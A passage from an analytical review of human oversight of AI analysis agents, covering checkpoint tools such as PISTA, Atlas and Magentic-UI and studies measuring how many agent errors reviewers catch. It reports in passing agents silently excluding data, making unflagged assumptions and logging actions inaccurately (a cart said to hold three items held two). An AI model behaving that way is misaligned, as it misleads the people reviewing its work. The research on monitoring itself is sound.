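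However, one participant using Stepwise felt less need to validate the result because they had been inspecting every step. That is reasonable if the inspections were good, but a final check can catch problems that aren't visible in any single step. Several participants wanted to see a result before they looked at any assumptions, and one explained that the code would probably contain errors even if the plan looked reasonable. Participants also found Phasewise, which puts the most information on the screen, significantly more overwhelming than the chat.

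The users' wish to see results first conflicts with the argument for signing off on decisions before anyone knows the answer. Kazemitabaar and colleagues side with the users, suggesting that a tool could first attempt the whole task and then let people correct it in detail. This makes sense for exploring a dataset, where people revise their questions as they go, but not for testing a hypothesis.

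### PISTA: halting when the data or the logic changes

An agent working in a spreadsheet puts its choices directly into the cells that the user will hand over to someone else. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) designed PISTA, an agent that runs as a Microsoft Excel add-in, and describe it in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*.

Before it starts, PISTA shows the actions it plans and an editable list of decisions the user may want to weigh in on, such as how to handle missing values. It then works in steps and stops after changing the data or the logic of a calculation, for example by writing a formula or adding a column. It also stops after making a choice that affects later steps, such as building a pivot table instead of adding up the figures with formulas. It groups all the small operations needed for such a change into one step, because in an earlier test with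 eight people, too many small steps disrupted the work and overly large ones were hard to check.

A rule like this spares people from approving trivial choices, but it takes judgement to decide which choices will affect later steps, and any wrongly classed as harmless would go through without approval. Lee, Kuo and Ma (2026) propose a similar list in *Agentic Dashboards*, a position paper about analysis workspaces that an agent assembles. They suggest that a preview or approval may be necessary when a decision substantially transforms the data, changes the method or the display, or discards earlier work. They add that written instructions to the agent may not be enough to enforce such limits, and that some need to be built into the program. For instance, a rule that counts rows before and after each step would catch every exclusion, however the model describes it.

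At each stop, a side panel explains what the agent did and why, and shows the formula and the cells it reads and writes. In the earlier test, the tool highlighted every cell that changed, which people found overwhelming. One lookup formula may fill 500 cells, and a reviewer can judge the formula far more quickly than the cells. The user can ask a question about the step or type a correction that applies only to that step. If the correction changes something that later steps use, PISTA branches, much as Stepwise does.

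Sixteen people with Excel experience, most of them graduate students and the rest finance professionals, tried PISTA and a baseline agent on two tasks. Each task had five requirements, such as writing a price formula that draws on several products or removing duplicates that differ only in capitalization. The baseline changed the spreadsheet directly and then wrote a summary.

| Measure | PISTA | Baseline | Statistical test reported |
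|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 | None |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 | None |
| Prompts per session | 3.18 or 2.19 | 4.00 | p < 0.001, for 2.19 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 | p < 0.001 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 | p = 0.015 |

Sabouri and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference in success or in issues found. They call the success rates comparable, and the gap of 0.03 is too small to support a conclusion given the small sample and the wide spread between participants (standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.40). Participants met only about half of the requirements with or without PISTA. The difference in issues found is about one extra issue for every three sessions. They also give two figures for the number of prompts with PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19, without explaining why. Both are below the baseline's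 4.00, but only the smaller one comes with a test.

The issue count is also hard to interpret. It includes issues that the tool flagged as well as those the user spotted, and PISTA flags more by design. Sabouri and colleagues do not report how many issues each session contained, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate or tell whether the extra issues were real mistakes.

PISTA users explained more of the agent's steps and formulas, whereas baseline users mostly talked about errors. This is good evidence that PISTA users followed the process better, but weaker evidence of oversight, because a person can describe a formula accurately without noticing that it is the wrong one.

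Participants also said that they trusted PISTA more. One "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking as a result, while another trusted it more even when checking by hand. Sabouri and colleagues regard this as a step towards calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how reliable the system is. That is hard to accept, because the share of requirements met stayed almost the same in their own figures, so the added trust did not reflect better work. The participant who checked less is a warning that stopping for sign-off can in itself reassure people.

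### Taking part or reviewing afterwards

Sabouri and colleagues argue from this trial that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review of finished work is the wrong remedy. If they are right, a checkpoint during a run is worth much more than any report at the end.

Testing this would require showing two groups the same information about an agent's decisions, one during the run and the other after it. Sabouri and colleagues instead made the PISTA trial's baseline by removing every PISTA feature: the halts, the explanations, the display of formulas, the list of decisions, the suggested questions, the single-step corrections and the branches. Any of these could have caused the differences, and nearly all of them could also appear on a screen that opens once the agent has finished.

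The evidence that taking part catches errors a later review would miss is mainly participants' comments. One said the walkthrough showed them a decision about conditional formatting that they would not have thought to check. Several said the list of decisions flagged discrepancies they would otherwise have missed. These comments support showing people the decisions, but they would support a good summary at the end almost as well.

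The contrast with earlier tools is also less sharp than Sabouri and colleagues suggest. They write that Phasewise, Stepwise and similar systems are all built on the assumption that the user's role begins after the agent acts. But Stepwise lets users take part earlier, by rewriting an assumption before the code for that step exists. When Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared Stepwise with a chat, they found no significant difference in errors.

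Even without a trial, it is clear that stopping midway lets people correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. This matters more when earlier decisions are hard to change. If changing an early decision means redoing everything by hand, people will hesitate to do it after the run, as some did with Stepwise. If the system can rerun only the affected parts, a late correction takes much less work. But someone still has to find the mistake, and a finished analysis gives them more to search through.

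### Diagrams and plans that people can edit

Bai, Huang and Li designed *TexeraAgent*, which they presented at a workshop in May 2026, so that corrections would take little work. The agent builds an analysis as a dataflow, a diagram in which each box is an operation on the data and the arrows show what passes from one box to the next. A person can follow the diagram without reading code, open any box to see its settings, change the diagram directly or interrupt the run. The system saves a version after every change. When someone corrects an earlier box, the system branches from that version and reuses the results of all boxes that the correction does not affect.

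Bai and colleagues illustrate this with an analyst named Alice, who asks for the average rating of each film genre. After joining the film and ratings tables, the agent notices many missing ratings and, without being asked, adds a box that drops those rows. Alice sees in the joined table's statistics that about 20% of the ratings are missing, and follows the arrows to the box that removes them. She clicks on the step that created the box and asks the agent to treat missing ratings as zero, to avoid inflating the averages. The agent does so, and the genres' average ratings fall by 0.6.

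The example is meant to show oversight working, and it does when Alice finds the hidden exclusion, but her correction is probably worse than what the agent did. A film that nobody rated has not received a rating of zero. If a genre's real average is 3 and a fifth of its ratings are missing, counting those as zeros gives 2.4, which accounts for a fall of exactly this size. Dropping the rows could also bias the averages if the missing ratings differ from the others, but zero is almost certainly the wrong replacement. A checkpoint that lets people change a decision also lets them introduce errors, and an agent that accepts every edit won't catch them. A useful checkpoint would also show the consequences of the reviewer's change and prompt the reviewer to consider why a rating might be missing.

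Bai and colleagues did not run a user study. They report that their agent scored 76.9% on 104 benchmark tasks, while an agent that wrote scripts with the same model scored 63.5%, both without human help. The result suggests that the model works better with dataflows than with scripts, but it doesn't show whether dataflows work well for a reviewer.

WaitGPT, which Liwenhan Xie and colleagues published in 2024, applies a similar idea to ordinary chat assistants. According to Sabouri and colleagues, it turns the code into a diagram as the model writes it, showing the table before and after each operation, so a user can follow the analysis and redirect it along the way. This view would suit exclusions especially well, since the drop from 200 rows to 188 appears at the step that caused it. Sabouri and colleagues credit WaitGPT with helping people decide what to change. They think the remaining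 difficulty is phrasing the change, because people in their own trial could find a problem and still struggle to word the correction.

Other systems let people edit the agent's plan. Feng, August and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa* for scientific researchers, who write and run a plan with an agent inside a document. The document shows each task, who does it and its progress. People can reorder, rewrite or delete steps, and can alternate between planning and carrying out the work. A researcher could also keep a step for themselves, which an approve-or-reject button does not allow. For example, the person who ran the reaction-time experiment might choose the exclusion rule and leave the rest to the agent. Magentic-UI, an agent for general tasks on the web, also lets users revise its plan before and during a run.

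However, researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) said that plans written in ordinary language did not settle how the agent resolved ambiguities during the work. One had confirmed that the agent followed the intended plan, but later found an implementation error that affected the result.

### Atlas: reviewing a run that nobody watched

Some agents now work for hours, and few people will stay to approve each step. *AdaLens* (2026) offers an interactive storyline for monitoring and steering these long analyses as they run. Suh and colleagues designed Atlas for someone who comes back after the run has finished.

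They first interviewed 12 researchers and engineers, whose agent runs had lasted from under half an hour to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had set the sample size to 20 instead of 2,000. Another noticed that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated an entire experiment, but only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

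Atlas draws the run as a tree, with the research question at the root and a node for each turn the agent took. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reason for ruling them out. Clicking on a node opens a card that explains what the agent did, what the step produced and how it was meant to serve the question. The tree partly solves a problem faced by Miao and colleagues' reviewers, whose summaries left out the other models the agent had tried. But it can show only the alternatives in the agent's record, so it has no branch where the agent made a choice without treating it as one.

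In the trial, 14 researchers each submitted two research questions of their own, and an agent worked unattended on each question for an average of about 84 minutes. Each researcher then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat and a document viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. A typical run contained 22 options that the agent had put off and 6 that it had ruled out.

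Participants rated Atlas much higher for helping them understand what the agent had decided (a median of 6.0 against 3.8), and all 14 preferred it for that purpose. They also reported a lower workload (a median of 8.8 against 12.0 on a 20-point scale). The comparison is fairer than PISTA's in one important respect, because the standard workspace contained the same list of pursued, postponed and rejected options. However, the list was in the chat text, where participants often failed to find the options. The improvement in ratings came largely from arranging the same information differently.

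This counts against the claim that better review afterwards cannot help much, but does not refute it, because Suh and colleagues collected only ratings. They planted no errors and had no correct answers to compare with, and they state that the study does not establish better verification accuracy. The trials of Stepwise and PISTA showed that people who feel they understand an agent's decisions may or may not be better at spotting a bad one.

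Some participants found the two workspaces about equally useful for questions such as whether two findings contradicted each other or whether a finding addressed the research question. The tree helped them find a decision, but they still needed knowledge of the subject to judge it. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that being able to inspect an analysis does not make it correct.

Six of the participants then used Atlas for about a week on their own work. They mostly searched and summarised literature, and only one analysed a dataset, so the study shows little about exclusions or regression models. One participant thought from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. The failure resembles the unopened data files in the study by Bertran and colleagues, except that a person caught this one.

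Participants repeatedly wanted to act on what they saw in the tree, for example by reopening a path the agent had ruled out, but by then the run was over. One asked for checkpoints before important decisions. Two participants looked for the reasoning behind a branch and found only the sequence of steps. Suh and colleagues leave two additions for future work: letting users intervene and recording the criteria behind each decision.

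## Experiments that count the errors reviewers catch

To measure how many of the errors reviewers catch, an experimenter must know beforehand where the errors are. PISTA's issue counts couldn't show this because nobody knew how many issues a session contained. The experimenter can either plant a mistake in a sound analysis or collect mistakes the AI made by itself and have experts label them. The AI's own mistakes are more realistic, but people may disagree about whether a given choice was a mistake.

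The experimenter also has to include correct work to count false alarms. Few experiments on AI-made work meet both conditions, and those that do mostly use web searches, everyday errands or program code.

### Ten business users and eight flawed analyses

Virk and Liu (2025) used data analyses in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least once a month, and had no professional programming or data science experience.

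Each participant judged eight analyses of the same table, which held 27 weeks of marketing and sales figures for an imaginary television company. The analyses answered broad questions a manager might ask, such as which factors predict sales, how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, and why sales jump on certain dates. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote code for each question, rewrote it until it ran without errors, and explained its method and results in plain language. Virk and Liu hid the code and corrected the explanations where they did not match it, so participants read a more accurate account than an agent's own summary usually is.

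Virk and Liu also took several steps to make participants suspicious of the AI. A highlighted note with each task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the best three earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay.

Even so, participants did not find any of the flaws consistently. Many were noticed by only one person in ten, and some by nobody, including some that Virk and Liu class as safety-critical because they could lead directly to a bad decision.

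Participants were better at objecting to what the AI wrote than at noticing what it left out. When it created new variables to help predict sales, nobody named a variable it should have added. When it explained the peaks in sales without considering holidays, most participants did not object. They knew that holidays affect sales, as anyone in marketing does, but did not apply that knowledge when reading a paragraph about statistical method.

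Another flaw was that the AI reported a correct number in a form reviewers could not judge. It compared two models for predicting sales, picked the one with the lower mean squared error, and reported that error as about 133,936,095. This is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales, so its square root, about 11,600, is roughly how far a typical prediction misses. Whether a miss of that size matters depends on how large weekly sales are, and a sales manager could tell at once if the screen showed the square root. One marketing associate read the explanation and approved of comparing two models. A chief marketing officer objected that the explanation offered no data or illustration to support the result.

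Some objections were wrong. A real estate manager, for example, thought the AI should use more of the data for testing than for training. Virk and Liu mention such objections but do not count them. All eight analyses contained a flaw, so the survey cannot measure how often reviewers object to a sound analysis.

Some of the flaws are also debatable. When the AI looked for the settings that would maximise sales, it kept each one within the range the company had already tried. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw, which all ten participants missed, because they consider spending more on advertising than ever before an obvious strategy. But the task specified "reasonable ranges", and the AI used a random forest, which predicts by averaging past outcomes and so can't reliably predict sales outside the ranges already tried. A statistician might well have approved the restriction. If experts can disagree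 about what counts as an error, the detection rate depends partly on who wrote the list of errors.

Virk and Liu also report that 72% of the flaws participants identified involved technical content, and take this as a sign that people without technical training can assess technical claims. But six of the paper's eight example flaws are technical, so participants could have reached a similar figure by noticing flaws at random.

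### Separate steps and listed alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions because they were hard to spot in paragraphs of text, or accepted them because no alternative came to mind. They tested both ideas in a second survey with 18 people. Each person judged four analyses that explained the decisions in numbered steps, and four more that also listed two alternatives for each step. For example, one alternative to mean squared error was R-squared, the share of the variation in sales that the model explains, which runs from 0 to 100% and is much easier to read.

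Numbered steps clearly helped people notice only one flaw. The AI had been asked about the best price within a range but had tested only $1,000. In the first survey, 5 of 10 people noticed this with plain paragraphs, 8 of 9 with numbered steps, and 4 of 9 with steps and alternatives.

Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups, shows that these differences could be due to chance. When 8 of 9 people in one group and 5 of 10 in the other noticed the flaw, 13 of the 19 noticed it in all. If the layout made no difference, the same 13 would have noticed it in either version, and chance alone would have put them in one group or the other. There are 27,132 ways to choose which 13 of the 19 people notice, and in 3,822 of them the split between the groups is at least as unlikely as the one that occurred. That is 14% (p = 0.14), and researchers usually want less than 5% before they rule out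 chance. Comparing 8 of 9 with 4 of 9 gives p = 0.13.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Virk and Liu examined many flaws and chose this one because its detection rate improved the most, but a large gap will appear by chance if one compares enough flaws. They also had the AI write new answers for the second survey, so the two groups read different analyses. Reliably distinguishing a 50% detection rate from an 80% one would take roughly 40 people per version, if each person judged the flaw once.

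The results for alternatives are no clearer. People who saw alternatives found the most flaws on four tasks, and people who saw only the numbered steps found the most on three. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives can prompt readers to think harder but overwhelm them when the content is too technical. That may be true, but groups of nine could also produce this pattern by chance.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) offers some support for showing alternatives. It reports two studies in which people checked an AI's answers, knowing that the AI was usually but not always right. In the first study, arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. But neither study found an overall advantage for the methods it tested, which a checkpoint designer would miss by looking only at the cases where the AI was wrong.

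Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and a current agent would be unlikely to test one price when the question is about a range. The mistakes that remain in a newer agent's work are probably harder to see, more like the exclusion of the twelve slow people in the reaction-time example. If so, 5 out of 10 may overstate what a reviewer of similar background would catch now.

### Magentic-UI: approving plans and actions on the web

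Magentic-UI, the web agent whose plan users can revise, also waits for the user's approval before any action that cannot be undone, such as a payment. Users can take over the browser at any time. While the agent works, the screen shows a written trace of its steps alongside screenshots. At the end, it shows a summary with the final answer.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could intervene as they liked. The researchers then checked each result by hand.

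| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Altogether, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result, although a person could edit the plan and step in. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Only two people learned of this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

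The one wrong pizza order happened because a participant trusted the agent's own log. The participant had added two side dishes, and the log recorded three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Someone else noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and trusted it anyway, so a reviewer who has a concern may still not refuse.

### A checklist of requirements and assumptions

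Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays for the second study. The Flowchart drew the agent's steps as boxes and arrows. The Citation display justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The Specification left out most of the process and listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for instance that a museum membership did not need to cover guests.

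The researchers made these displays by hand from the agent's trace. They ticked every requirement that the agent claimed in the trace to have met, whether or not the claim was true, as a real product might well do.

Each participant used all three displays to judge finished answers to web questions, with two wrong answers and one right answer per display. The third study had 12 new participants and compared Magentic-UI's original trace with one that added requirements, assumptions and highlighted evidence. Each participant judged four answers with each version, half of them wrong, and could search the web while judging.

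The two studies included sound answers and therefore give both halves of the picture. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report percentages and averages, from which it is possible to work out the counts:

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Sound answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart (second study) | 9 of 23 | 1 of 12 |
| Citation (second study) | 12 of 23 | 2 of 12 |
| Specification (second study) | 15 of 23 | 0 of 12 |
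| Original trace (third study) | 13 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Trace with requirements and assumptions (third study) | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

People missed nearly half of the wrong answers but rarely flagged a correct one, so most of their errors were accepting answers they should have refused. The Specification did best in the second study, but each display had its own questions, and the Specification's may have been easier. People also took longer with it, about 525 seconds per answer compared with 390 for the other two displays, and went back to the full trace more often.

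People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one said they would have done much the same. P15 accepted a wrong answer for this reason in Gu and colleagues' returns task. People who used the Flowchart, which displayed the process most prominently, caught the fewest errors.

### What the effect sizes mean

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results of the third study as Hedges' g, which measures the size of a difference relative to the ordinary variation between results. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how far individual results typically lie from their average), reduced slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate this ratio.

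People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the original trace and 230 seconds with the new display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds in both groups. The 41-second difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and g is −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means the new display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

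Because g has no units, it allows a difference in seconds to be compared with a difference in points on a rating scale, but it does not show whether either difference could be due to chance. The confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, helps to judge that. For the time saved, the interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, so the data are compatible with no saving.

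The new display had a small effect on accuracy (g = 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94). People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original trace and 37 with the new display. They rejected two fewer sound answers with the new display but caught the same number of wrong ones.

It did make people more confident. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). The interval for g, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and it may be too narrow because the calculation treats the judgments as independent even though the same 12 people made all of them.

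The averages for confidence contain a further warning for anyone who wants to record it at sign-off.

| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the original trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted something wrong, so a company could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, this difference in confidence disappeared. The groups are small (between 11 and 24 judgments each), so the pattern could be due to chance. But a plausible explanation, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suggest, is that a row of green ticks reassures people even when some of the ticks are wrong.

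In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, people likewise became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to data analysis. The price of an aquarium ticket is easier to verify than a regression because a reviewer can look it up, and many participants in the third study redid the task themselves. They had about five minutes for each answer and no other work to do. But they had not asked the questions and knew little about the subject, whereas someone who ran an experiment would know more when reviewing its analysis.

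### Plausible plans with known flaws

In the second and third studies, people reviewed answers that were already finished. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) instead tested approval before and during a run. Its 248 participants, recruited online, make it by far the largest of these experiments. The agent, based on GPT-3.5, handled six everyday errands in a simulated environment. He and colleagues chose the errands so that the agent's plan was flawed for three and sound for the other three.

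The experiment had four groups of participants. One could edit the plan before it ran (plan-level approval), another could approve or correct each action as the agent took it (step-level approval), a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. All participants had to say whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

These are the results for the 63 people who could not intervene at all, so that their answers concern the agent's original plan:

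| Errand | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people distrusted 14% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones. The group that could only correct the agent's actions, and so also saw unedited plans, distrusted 11% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones. A reviewer who distrusted plans at random would do as well. People's trust usually matched the experts' verdict on the three sound plans, so they would seem to be good judges if only those plans were counted.

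The clearest example is the currency errand, which required two exchanges. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one exchange undone. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet most people trusted the plan, perhaps because it mentioned both exchanges and seemed complete.

He and colleagues count trust in the plan for the credit card payment as misplaced because experts found a defect in it. But the question was whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome, and 78% of the runs did, so some of that trust was reasonable. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but when the agent carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request, which nobody could have caught by reviewing the plan.

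### What approval changed

Letting people edit the plan helped a little with the currency exchanges, raising the success rate from 0% with the original plan to between 10% and 13%. Approving each action didn't help, because the plan had no step for the missing exchange and people could not add one. Step-level approval is therefore especially weak at catching omissions, since nothing prompts the reviewer to ask about a missing step.

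For the trip to Japan, step-level approval raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, because people could see that the itinerary was wrong and override it. More than three-quarters of the runs still went wrong, even though people could compare the agent's choice with the request.

Editing also made sound plans worse. The three sound plans all started at 5 on the experts' five-point scale and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. The alarm had the worst result, with success rates of 95% and 89% in the two groups that could not edit the plan, and 75% and 82% in the two that could. Averaged over all six errands, plan quality was slightly lower when people could edit the plans.

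People who can rewrite an agent's decisions may make a good decision worse. Experiments in which people only answer "right" or "wrong" cannot measure this kind of false alarm. In the film example from Bai and colleagues, Alice made such a change when she replaced missing ratings with zeros. The designer of a checkpoint that allows rewriting needs to know how often people make good decisions worse, as well as how often they repair bad ones.

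People who edited plans were less confident in them, and found the work more demanding, than people who could not edit them. Editing did not make people better at judging which plans to trust, although He and colleagues had expected it to. They had reasoned that editing a plan is like debugging and puts people in a critical frame of mind.

The experiment has limits as a guide to data analysis. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current agent would probably not merge two exchanges into one step. All three flawed plans were for errands that people considered riskier, which may have affected their trust. The payments were simulated, so participants risked only a five-pence bonus for each good plan and each correct result. Still, the experiment had a large sample and included both sound plans and plans with known flaws, and people approved them almost regardless of quality.

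### Silent defects in code

Errors are easier to identify in program code than in a travel booking, because tests can establish whether code works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks the agent produced correct code. On others it introduced a defect that failed the automatic checks, so people could see something was wrong. On the rest it introduced a silent defect, which passed the checks.

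People readily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. Some ran generic checks unrelated to the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

Nearly all the decisions in a data analysis resemble the silent defects, because the code runs without errors whether the decision is right or wrong. If visible failure is what makes people look closely, a data analysis will rarely give them that signal. A checkpoint that counts exclusions by group could add one by showing the count in red whenever one group loses more people than the other.

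### The trial nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to have given data scientists or statisticians AI-made analyses with planted exclusions, leakage or wrong models and counted how many of these errors they caught. Leakage occurs when a model's training includes information it should not have, such as data from the test set, which makes the results look better than they are. Leakage would suit such a trial because it is common, serious and easy to plant.

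The review by doctoral-level statisticians in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* comes closest to an experiment that counts the errors reviewers catch. Miao and colleagues did not tell the reviewers that an AI had written the analyses, so prejudice for or against AI could not affect the verdicts. Most of the analyses passed, but because the study had no planted errors and no answer key, this could mean either that the analyses were sound or that the reviewers missed errors. Agreement between reviewers cannot show which is true. It is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, and Miao and colleagues point out that kappa can be low simply because nearly everything passed.

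Another approach is to count failures in finished work, with and without sign-off. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, ran 200 complete social-science projects with the same language model. In half of them, agents worked from start to finish without human approval. In the other half, a person had to approve the research question, the argument for treating the estimate as causal, and the decision to publish. Three experts evaluated each run and found critical failures in 72% of the runs without approval and 16% of those with it.

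The difference is large, but the approvals were not the only thing that changed. In the runs with approval, fixed programs prepared the data and computed the estimates, while in the others the model wrote its own code for both. An additional 80 runs suggest that the fixed programs and the human approvals each helped. A run with approval could also end in a documented refusal, so some of the improvement may come from refusals that kept bad papers from being written. Refusing bad projects is a legitimate success for a checkpoint, but failure rates alone cannot show how many sound projects the approvers turned away. Zhu and colleagues say they did not measure how the approvers behaved, such as how much time they spent.

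Approval only partly solved the hardest problem, which was making a credible causal argument. The experts still found the argument not credible in 35% of the runs with approval, compared with 69% of the runs without it. The 16% rate of critical failures is presumably lower because it uses a stricter definition of failure.

This gap also exists outside data analysis. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in investigations that draw on public sources, calls human oversight the most often proposed and least evaluated part of responsible practice. The review describes one carefully designed set of checkpoints whose designers did not test whether analysts catch an agent's errors there. It also describes a test in which ten expert reviewers accepted fabricated reports about cyber threats as often as they accepted real ones.

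One could build the missing trial from matched pairs. *Tampered ML* (2026) uses them to test language models as judges of machine-learning research. Each pair consists of a sound experimental design and a copy that differs only by one targeted flaw. Frontier models failed on many of the pairs, and the order in which they saw the two designs affected their answers. *Tampered ML* warns that real work is harder to judge, because a proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and comes without a sound version for comparison.

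For the reaction-time study, the flawed version could exclude everyone slower than two seconds, most of them from the treated group. The sound version could exclude the same number of people, equally from both groups, because they were recorded in the log as having switched to another window. Each statistician would see only one version, among other analyses, at a checkpoint where the agent waits for an answer. Reviewers who object to any exclusion would object to either version, so the difference between the two objection rates would show what share of reviewers had noticed the actual flaw.

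A trial like this could still miss how people behave at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the controlled studies in this field for relying mostly on artificial verification tasks and proxy measures. Volunteers would also expect to find mistakes, as participants did in the study by Gu and colleagues. An organisation could avoid this by slipping flawed analyses into its reviewers' ordinary queue, with their general consent, and withdrawing each one before anybody used it.

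## Planted errors in human work, and what AI checkers add

For decades, researchers have planted errors in spreadsheets, program code and manuscripts sent to journal reviewers. These experiments provide detection rates, which most trials of AI-made analyses lack.

### Spreadsheets, inspected alone and in threes

A faulty spreadsheet formula, like a bad exclusion in an agent's script, often produces a plausible number and no error message. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, put eight errors into a spreadsheet and asked 60 students to inspect it, making sure they did not rush. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They then inspected it again in twenty groups of three, and the groups reached 83%.

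The meetings added nothing beyond letting members combine their lists. No group found an error that all its members had missed alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) reports almost the same figure, 81%, from an experiment without meetings. Students worked alone, and the researchers then calculated what every possible group of three would have corrected, on average, by pooling results.

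If each person had an independent 63% chance of finding an error, three people would all miss it 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). Panko's groups missed 17% of the errors. The most likely reason is that some errors are hard for nearly everyone to find, so the second and third inspectors tend to miss the same ones as the first. The students were also overconfident when they inspected alone.

Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, summarises other experiments, most with lower detection rates. In a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, individuals found 56% of the errors in a spreadsheet. Certified accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones. People who inspect program code usually find 40% of the defects or fewer. In one code inspection study, individuals found 23% and teams of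 three found 44%.

Panko also estimates that developers leave errors in 2% to 5% of their formulas. At a 3% error rate, a model with 1,000 formulas would contain 30 errors. At the detection rates from the 1999 experiment, one careful inspector would miss 11 of them and three would miss 5. He advises against inspecting only the formulas that look risky. Complicated formulas contain more errors each, but there may be dozens of ordinary formulas for every complicated one, so most of the errors are probably in the ordinary ones. Similarly, if a checkpoint shows only the agent's decisions that someone has labelled important, most of the errors could be in the decisions it leaves out.

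### Manuscripts with errors added

Journal reviewers judge the design and analysis of a study, which is closer to what a signer does than reading formulas. In a trial published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues took three reports of randomised trials that journals had already accepted and added nine major and five minor errors to each. They sent the altered reports to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each one. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review, the average reviewer found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the report. That is 29% to 33%, about half the rate of Panko's students working alone. The standard deviation for the lowest average was 1.9, so a reviewer who found one major error and a reviewer who found four were both fairly typical.

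Training peer reviewers seems to have helped little. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four randomised trials with 616 reviewers, some of whom attended workshops, worked through a training package, had a mentor or received feedback on their reviews. On average, none of this improved their reports, although the trials' results varied so much that a modest effect remains possible. In the one trial that measured time, reviewers took just under two hours per manuscript with or without training. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that short courses had no effect or one that wore off, but suggests that longer, more structured training might still work.

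Experience does not predict good reviewing either. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) surveyed 306 experienced reviewers for one medical journal and compared their backgrounds with editors' scores for 2,856 of their reviews. According to *Peer Review*, no type of formal training or experience identified the better reviewers. However, *Problems with Peer Review* cites some data in which reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology tended to receive higher ratings. Both studies rely on editors' ratings, and an editor may rate a review highly without knowing which errors it missed.

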